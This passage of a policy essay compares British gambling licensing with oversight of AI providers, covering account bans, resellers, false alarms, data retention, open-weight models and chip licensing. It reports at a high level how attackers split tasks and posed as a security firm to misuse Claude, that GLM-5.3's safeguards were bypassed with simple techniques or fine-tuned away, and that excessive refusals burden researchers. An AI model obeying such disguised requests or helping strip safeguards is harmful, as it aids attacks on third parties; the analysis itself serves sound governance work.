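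The British rule also requires staff to review each automated decision, which would be expensive with so many accounts. At two minutes each, reviewing Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would take 380,000 hours, the work of roughly 420 full-time staff over the six months. A regulator could reasonably drop the requirement for batches of obviously fake accounts and keep it for verified customers and anyone who appeals.

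Evaluation would be the most difficult duty. A gambling company can compare the number of customers it contacts with published rates of problem gambling, but nobody publishes a rate of AI misuse. A regulator could get some evidence by planting test accounts. If independent testers opened 200 accounts that imitated known types of misuse and the provider caught 150, its detection rate for those types would be about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The result wouldn't cover methods the testers hadn't thought of, but it would be more informative than a count of bans, which rises when detection improves or abuse increases.

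### Models resold or built into other products

British rules make a licensed company answerable for the businesses through which its games reach players. Applied to an API provider, they would create roughly these duties:

1. Know which business customers pass the model on to other people, and who owns them.
2. Put the provider's own rules into their contracts, along with a right to see records and to end the deal quickly.
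3. Look for places where the model appears without permission.
4. Cut off the account responsible.

Anthropic comes close to the first two in its cyber programme. An approved company may use the relaxed safeguards only for its own security, and it needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic approves services where the company's own staff use the model and customers see only finished work, and defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. This is stricter than Britain's treatment of white labels, where a licensed company can add brands without asking the Gambling Commission about each one.

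The large cloud companies that sell Claude are the easy case because they are identifiable and have a lot to lose. Anthropic can also withhold a service from them. It offers the cyber programme on Amazon's Bedrock platform only to customers exempt from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged requests.

Unofficial resellers are harder to deal with. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites a study of "shadow" APIs, services that claim to offer a well-known model, in which 45.83% of checks on the model's identity failed. A website that advertises Claude may therefore be selling a different model. Asking the model doesn't settle it either, since about 300 attempts to get anonymous models to identify themselves produced no credible answer. Casino games, by contrast, are recognisable on screen, which is how the Commission spotted Evolution's.

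The provider has one advantage over Evolution, since it runs every copy of its model itself. If it keeps logs, it can buy access from a suspicious reseller, send an unusual phrase and search the logs for the account that passed it on. The invisible watermark that Anthropic now puts in text from its newest models can suggest that Claude wrote an answer, but it contains no information about the customer, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

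#### An app with 40,000 users

In a hypothetical example, a small company sells a study app with 40,000 users, whom it knows only by email address. It sends 2 million requests a month to an API provider through a single account. The provider has checked the company's registration and its director's passport.

Suppose an app has 40,000 users, and one of them asks it 300 times in a month for help breaking into other people's computers. These requests make up 0.015% of the company's traffic. A classifier may catch some of them, but the provider sees only that they came from the app. It can refuse each request it catches, which leaves the user free to keep trying, or close the company's account, which cuts off the other 39,999 users.

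The provider would have a better choice if a small change to the contract required the app to attach a code to each request, such as a hash of the user's email address. The provider could then group requests by user without learning who anyone is. OpenAI and Anthropic already let developers attach such codes. The provider would see that all 300 requests carried the same code, refuse further requests with that code immediately and require the company to investigate within a day. The company could give the user's email address to the police if the case were serious enough.

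Requiring every user to show a passport would be a much heavier burden. Assuming $1.50 per check and one cent per API request, the checks would cost the company $60,000, as much as three months of API bills. They would also drive away pupils without passports. The person who made 300 bad requests might switch to an app that doesn't check passports.

A user can get around the code by registering again with a new email address, and a dishonest app could send a fresh code with every request. The provider could watch for both, since a normal app has users who return. It could ask for stronger checks only from apps that let people write their own prompts to a model with dangerous abilities, since there is little point in identifying the users of an app that only answers algebra questions.

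A regulator would also have to decide what the provider is responsible for when it has done all this and an app still deceives it. The British condition for game hosts, read literally, would put the provider in breach as soon as one user got past its checks. With millions of end users, the provider would constantly be in breach, so a duty to search regularly and act by a deadline makes even more sense here than for casino games.

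### Bets and prompts

A gambling company can add up a customer's stakes and losses over time and compare them with a threshold, so any system that checks losses would flag the customer who lost £17,900 in a day. Prompts are harder to compare because they may contain anything from a line of code to a medical history or half a novel. The number of requests is also a poor guide to danger, since one answer could help with a weapon while a billion others do routine work such as sorting customer emails.

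A customer's intent is even harder to judge. Penetration testers and criminal hackers ask a model for many of the same things, and the prompt doesn't show which of them have the system owner's permission. The attackers in the 2025 spying campaign split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm.

Vetted-access programmes rely on facts that documents can show, because providers can't directly check an applicant's intentions. Anthropic, for example, can check whether a testing firm has existed for a year, employs certified testers and has a real client. Casinos do something similar when they ask customers where their money came from. This works for professions that produce paperwork, but much less well for a gifted teenager who finds security flaws for fun.

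#### False alarms

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers want help with an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a provider should not close an account on one flag, and why it helps to look at behaviour across many requests.

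False alarms hinder researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some of them. Anthropic has reduced the problem since it launched Fable 5. Its newer biology safeguards go off 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and its cyber safeguards interrupt programmers about 60% less often. The cyber improvement comes partly from a looser rule that lets the public version look for software flaws but not write attacks that use them. These percentages don't show how many false alarms remain.

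Vetted access helps the people who get it, but individuals can apply only for the lowest cyber tier. Mythos 5.1 was at first released only to a set of American organisations, which leaves foreign researchers with the problem they had after the June order.

A mistaken ban can also affect more than the AI service. In February 2026 Google restricted or suspended paying customers who had reached its Gemini models through OpenClaw, a third-party AI agent. Some of them lost access to other parts of their Google accounts, according to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026). Google said it was responding to malicious use that was degrading the service. Even if Google was right about each customer, losing your email is a heavy penalty for connecting the wrong tool. A rule for providers could limit a first suspension to the AI service.

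#### Data that customers cannot share

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data. Before June, many had "zero data retention" agreements with Anthropic, and the new 30-day retention rule made the most capable models difficult for them to use.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

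This arrangement works well when a bank's employee is misbehaving or a thief has stolen its password, because the bank wants to know. It would work badly if the customer itself were the culprit, since the warning would go to the people it was about. Because the provider gives up the ability to investigate eligible companies, it first has to judge that they are trustworthy, which is in effect a suitability check.

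Short retention would hamper a regulator too. Ansari found in the companies' documents that OpenAI normally keeps its misuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its own for 90, or 60 for some of the most capable models. Petfre's failings went on for about eight months before the Gambling Commission identified them, and an inspector with 30 days of logs could not have reconstructed that period. British casinos must keep their customer due diligence records for five years after a customer leaves. An AI provider could delete the prompts after a month but keep a record of each warning and what it did about it. An inspector could then check the company's conduct without reading its customers' conversations, but could not check whether it had missed something.

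#### People who need to stay anonymous

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and plans to report their employers, and some live in countries where asking certain questions is dangerous. An AI company that knows a customer's name may therefore learn much more about that person than a gambling company, which learns that they gamble.

Storing identity documents with another firm, as Anthropic does with Persona, keeps them separate from customers' conversations, but that firm then holds a collection that would be valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

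It makes sense for providers to ask for identification only where a model can do unusual damage, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Someone hiding from a violent partner could then ask most questions without identifying themselves, because few of those questions need help with hacking or virology. A law requiring identification for every account would reduce privacy with little gain in safety. Limiting checks this way would become harder if future models were dangerous in more general ways, because their useful abilities would be harder to separate from the risky ones.

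### One customer, several providers

Britain also had to deal with customers who were turned away by one gambling company and went to another. People register once with GamStop, giving their name, date of birth and contact details, and choose how long to be banned. Every licensed online gambling company must turn them away until the ban ends. Companies must join the scheme as a condition of their licence, so none can profit by staying out.

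AI providers have no comparable system. A person banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day. If someone splits a project between three providers, each sees only part of the pattern, which removes much of the benefit of keeping logs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect companies that copy their models through distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft. They have a direct commercial interest in stopping this copying, but less reason to warn one another about fraudsters who pay their bills. They may also worry that jointly refusing customers would break competition law. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on this for cloud companies.

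One important weakness of GamStop as a template for an AI exclusion list is that the people on it asked to be there, so most of them have reason to give their real details, while a banned attacker will give false ones. Nevada's list of people whom casinos must exclude is a better comparison, and it works because casinos can recognise a face at the door. An AI exclusion list would need verified identities, which most AI accounts don't have.

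A shared ban list would also spread mistakes. Someone Anthropic wrongly bans today can use a competitor during the appeal. If other providers had copied its list in the first half of 2026, the 42,000 customers who won their appeals would have lost access to those providers too while they waited.

A shared list could start with the vetted-access programmes, whose members have already proved who they are and are few enough for staff to review each case. OpenAI would want to know, for example, if Anthropic had expelled a penetration tester for attacking real companies. Each entry would need a stated reason, an expiry date and a way to appeal outside the company that added it.

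## Open-weight models: AI without an operator to license

A customer banned by every API provider can still download an open-weight model and run it. Fable 5 went offline within hours in June 2026 because Anthropic and a few cloud companies held every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist or who has them.

### What publishing the weights changes

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they come to about 1.5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in under four hours. Moonshot can't recall the copies. It also can't see what people ask them, because requests go to the computer holding the copy, whose owner may keep no logs.

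Many of the safeguards on a hosted model are separate programs that run beside it. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai protected its GLM-5.3 model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, leaving only the trained refusals.

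These refusals are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but SaferAI, a non-profit, found much the same with the previous version. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. A user can also remove refusals by training the model further.

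Moonshot tried a more durable method, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3.

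Running the model is harder than downloading it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1.5 terabytes needs at least 19 of them, or in practice three servers with eight each. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $60 an hour, which most hobbyists could not afford but a company or a criminal gang could. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

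### The companies behind Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October through its own apps and API and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It then published them on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This allowed other companies to sell access to the model too. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* advertises access at $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it produces. Customers can also pay to train the model further.

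| Role | Who | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and first host | Moonshot AI | China |
| Download site | Hugging Face | United States |
| Host of the published model | Together AI | United States |
| Host of the earlier Kimi K3 | Fireworks AI, through Microsoft's Foundry platform | United States |
| People running private copies | Unknown | Anywhere |

For twelve days, Moonshot was an ordinary API provider, and the Chinese government could have stopped the model with an order to one company. After 4 November, the same order would not have stopped Together AI's service.

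Moonshot requires large users of Kimi K3 to buy commercial licences, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). These licences are private contracts for using the company's work. Moonshot could sue a large business that ignored the terms, but it would be unlikely to find someone running a private copy for a few weeks.

### Conditions, customer checks and revocation

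The tools of gambling licensing depend on who runs the model:

| Tool | Closed model on the provider's servers | Open-weight model on a commercial host | Open-weight model on the user's own or rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Bind the provider | Bind the developer until release, and the host afterwards | Bind the developer until release |
| Customer checks | The provider makes them | The host can make them | Nobody makes them, since the operator is also the user |
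| Revocation | Stops the model everywhere | Stops one host | Has no service to stop |

Conditions can still bind a developer before it publishes a model's weights. A regulator could require outside tests, or a minimum period in which the model is available only through an API. It could later fine a developer that skipped these steps, but the fine would not affect the copies. The search duty that might suit Evolution, the casino games supplier, would also achieve less here, because Evolution could block its games on an illegal site but Moonshot cannot switch off a copy it finds.

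Customer checks are still possible when a company sells access to an open-weight model. Together AI and Fireworks hold account and payment records and can see the traffic, so either could do most of the checks that Anthropic does on its own customers. A person who downloads the weights and runs the model is both the operator and the only customer, so there is no separate operator to check or report their use.

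The threat of revocation also has some effect on an open-weight developer that has another business to protect. If a government licensed hosted AI, it could revoke a company's licence for publishing a different model's weights in breach of the licence conditions. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, would have a great deal to lose, but the threat would not affect a research group with no hosted service.

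#### Why an illegal casino is easier to wear down

To keep taking money, an unlicensed casino needs customers to find its site and payment services to process their deposits, so a regulator that fails to block it today can try again next week. It also has to advertise, which makes it visible.

Someone who has downloaded a model needs only hardware and electricity to run it. They make no further payments to the developer that a bank could refuse, and their copy still works if the download site goes offline. Even Augur, which had no operator, needed a working blockchain and another person to take the other side of each bet. A model on a private computer needs neither, and an attacker using one has good reason to keep that secret.

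### What a lead of a few months is worth

A licence that covered only hosted models would still matter while those models were ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

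The gap in hacking is wider. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

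| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

All of these estimates may understate the lead of the best laboratories, which also have unreleased models. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

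A restriction on hosted models can quickly lose its effect. On 4 November, less than five months after the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5, the newly published Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Anyone could now download a model that was more capable by this measure than the one the US government had withdrawn. The index measures general ability, so Kimi may not be as good at hacking.

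So a licence for hosted models mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and offered it only to trusted organisations. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 had made strong abilities of the same kind available to anyone.

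Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, and a comparable open model arrives after G months. The share of flaws still open when it arrives is

2^(−G/h)

If h is three months, a gap of six and a half months leaves 22% of the flaws unfixed, and a gap of three months leaves 50%. The value of h is invented, and the formula assumes, too optimistically, that a flaw is harmless once someone has written a fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

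API providers can extend their lead over open-weight models by making their own models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new measures at Anthropic against distillation, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. A licence condition could require such measures, but they would not slow a developer that reached the same ability through its own research.

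Customer checks do some good even if open models are only slightly behind closed ones. A banned gambler can often find the same games on an illegal site, but a banned hacker who turns to an open model has to use one that is probably several months behind.

### The remaining points of control

#### The developer

A government can act most effectively before a model is published, while one company holds the weights. But it can reach only developers that are in its territory or do business there. The White House's unpublished framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so it would not cover even American developers of those models. The EU's AI Act covers open models that pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall one. A withdrawal would remove the official download, but a recall would depend on every holder deleting their copy.

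#### Download sites

If Hugging Face deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro from its site, casual users would find it harder to get, but anyone who already had the file could post it elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had shared the weights over BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. Meta's takedown requests did not recover the copies. Removing a download is likely to work best in the first hours after it is posted.

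#### Hosting companies

Commercial hosts are the best target for licensing once a model's weights are public, because they are identifiable businesses with bank accounts and paying customers. For example, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 through Microsoft's Foundry platform. A regulator could license anyone who sells access to a model above a certain level of ability, whoever developed it, much as Britain licenses the hosts of casino games.

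If hosts needed a licence, they could lose it for ignoring misuse, which would give them a reason to check customers and monitor requests. Some customers would move to hosts abroad, as gamblers do. Others would rent servers and install the model themselves.

#### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company knows who is paying for a server but may not know what the customer runs on it. The proposed identity checks for people who rent computing power would probably miss customers who run open-weight models, because the checks are aimed at customers large enough to train a frontier model. Such training takes thousands of chips, while 24 chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A threshold low enough to include customers renting 24 chips would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

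Governments can also restrict chip sales to slow the next model. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, which Nvidia's boss disputes. The restrictions may also have made open release more attractive, because publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips when the developer is short of them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

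#### The deploying business

A bank or hospital that uses an open model already answers to a regulator, which can set rules for the finished service. Governments can also refuse to buy products built on certain models. These measures help against careless deployment but do nothing to stop an attacker, who has no licence to revoke.

American officials have considered several of these routes for Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations. Supplying them with American technology generally requires a licence. The list is poorly suited to open weights because running a downloaded file sends nothing to its developer. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on the list over distillation. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration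 reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a complete ban would be nearly impossible to enforce.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Some researchers want to use hardware to create the continuing relationship that open-weight models lack. Weights are easy to copy, but advanced chips are scarce physical objects that only a few companies can make. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), so a rule for them need not affect phones or laptops.

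They describe a scheme called offline licensing, which would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a meter and a cryptographic lock into each chip.
2. A licensing authority signs a digital permit that names the chip and allows a certain amount of calculation.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its own work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new permit.

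The chip does not need an internet connection, which is why the licence is called "offline". If the owner breaks the rules, the authority doesn't issue another licence, so a regulator would not have to find the server and seize it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case. The processor could require a current licence only for computations above a set size, and could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. If someone opened the case, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

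#### Technical limits

Nobody has yet shown that such a lock can resist a government with a laboratory and plenty of chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper-proofing, privacy, cost and the long lead time before large-scale use as open problems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

A further problem is that the rule would not cover chips already sold. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, those chips would make up an eighth of it after three years. Controlling the rest might be enough to govern the training of the largest new models. But 24 old chips could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the scheme could do little about models that are already public.

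A simple meter also counts only calculations, so it can't distinguish writing an attack from answering customer emails if both use the same amount. The more elaborate design could tie a model to approved chips and keep its safeguards in place, but only if the developer encrypted the weights and never published them openly.

#### Political limits

Whoever issues chip licences could shut down a data centre, cutting off every hospital or newspaper that used it. The Commerce Department's June order affected only two models, but a refusal to renew chip licences could stop every model running on those chips at once. Other countries would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could switch off, and China makes AI chips of its own.

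Petrie and colleagues try to answer this with a design that is open to inspection and rules that a group of states controls jointly. They also suggest baseline rules that would permanently allow certain kinds of work. These ideas address the right worry, but they depend on an agreement between governments that do not trust one another, and no such agreement exists at present.

### Decentralised training and inference

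Chip licensing relies on large models needing large data centres. Several projects try to avoid this need by training models on linked computers in many places. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. They combine the summaries and repeat the process. Sending fewer updates makes up for internet connections that are much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

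In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model using up to 14 machines at a time on three continents. By March 2026 the Covenant project had trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using a blockchain to coordinate strangers who could join without permission.

A standard estimate of the calculations used in training is

6 × parameters × tokens

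For Covenant, multiplying 6 by 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The frontier threshold in the state laws is 10²⁶, roughly 200 times as much. Prime Intellect's model, which also used about a trillion tokens, took 6 × 10²², so the compute used in decentralised training rose eightfold in about 16 months. If that growth continued, a decentralised run would reach 10²⁶ around 2029. This forecast relies on only two projects, and the largest companies will be using more compute by then.

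Modifying a published model is a more immediate possibility. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, so a network that could not afford to build K3 might be able to add abilities that K3's developer left out.

Networks for inference (running a finished model) are small and slow. Petals, a volunteer project from 2022, puts different layers of a model on different people's computers and passes each request along the chain. Its developers reported up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 63 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and a volunteer who dropped out would interrupt the chain.

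These networks, like betting services that run on smart contracts, usually involve identifiable people. Prime Intellect has staff and investors, and a project that pays participants in tokens needs exchanges that will trade them. A regulator could act against those companies, but the software would remain available to anyone who wanted to start another network.

### The debate over open release

Users of an open model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or shut off, as The Decoder notes in its report on AISI's tests. The Fable 5 order illustrated the last of these advantages, since the Europeans who lost access to Mythos could not have lost access to a model they already held.

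Some uses would never interest a large provider. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that works offline on a phone. Neither needs a frontier model, so a limit on only the most capable systems would not affect them.

A broader argument for open weights concerns power. If people could use advanced AI only through licensed companies, those companies and the governments that licensed them would decide who got it and on what terms. A government could then pressure a handful of firms to cut off its critics. Publishing weights makes this much harder. It also restrains prices, because any host can undercut a company that charges too much.

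Releasing open-weight models spreads power less evenly than it first appears. Anyone can get the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but serving millions of people still takes a great many chips, which the largest companies own. Some critics object to open-weight models on economic grounds. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "full AI communism" if most AI came from such models. OpenAI's main products are closed models, and Ball's remark is about who would pay for AI, not whether a particular release is dangerous.

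The strongest reason for a limit is that developers can't take a model back after publishing it. AISI calls the danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Because a developer can still publish after waiting six months, caution makes sense when nobody is sure what a model can do, even if most releases would turn out to be harmless.

How long to delay publishing a model's weights should depend on whether defenders can use the time. Software flaws can be fixed, so it makes sense to delay publishing a model with new hacking abilities while trusted organisations search their systems for them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. A permanent bar would be easier to justify for a model that gave real help with making a pandemic virus, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed in six months.

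Z.ai has already delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed it was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify a delay that way. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the delay did not produce lasting safeguards, but it gave defenders some notice. A legally required delay would need independent testers and a fixed maximum length. Otherwise, a regulator could block an open model indefinitely by never finishing its review.

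One country acting alone would achieve little at the moment. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the best open model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead of Ergo. The ban would have hurt American developers, and attackers would have downloaded the Chinese model. If China alone had stopped Moonshot, the best open model might have been up to three months less advanced, going by Raschka's figures. The two governments could delay open models more by acting together than either could alone.
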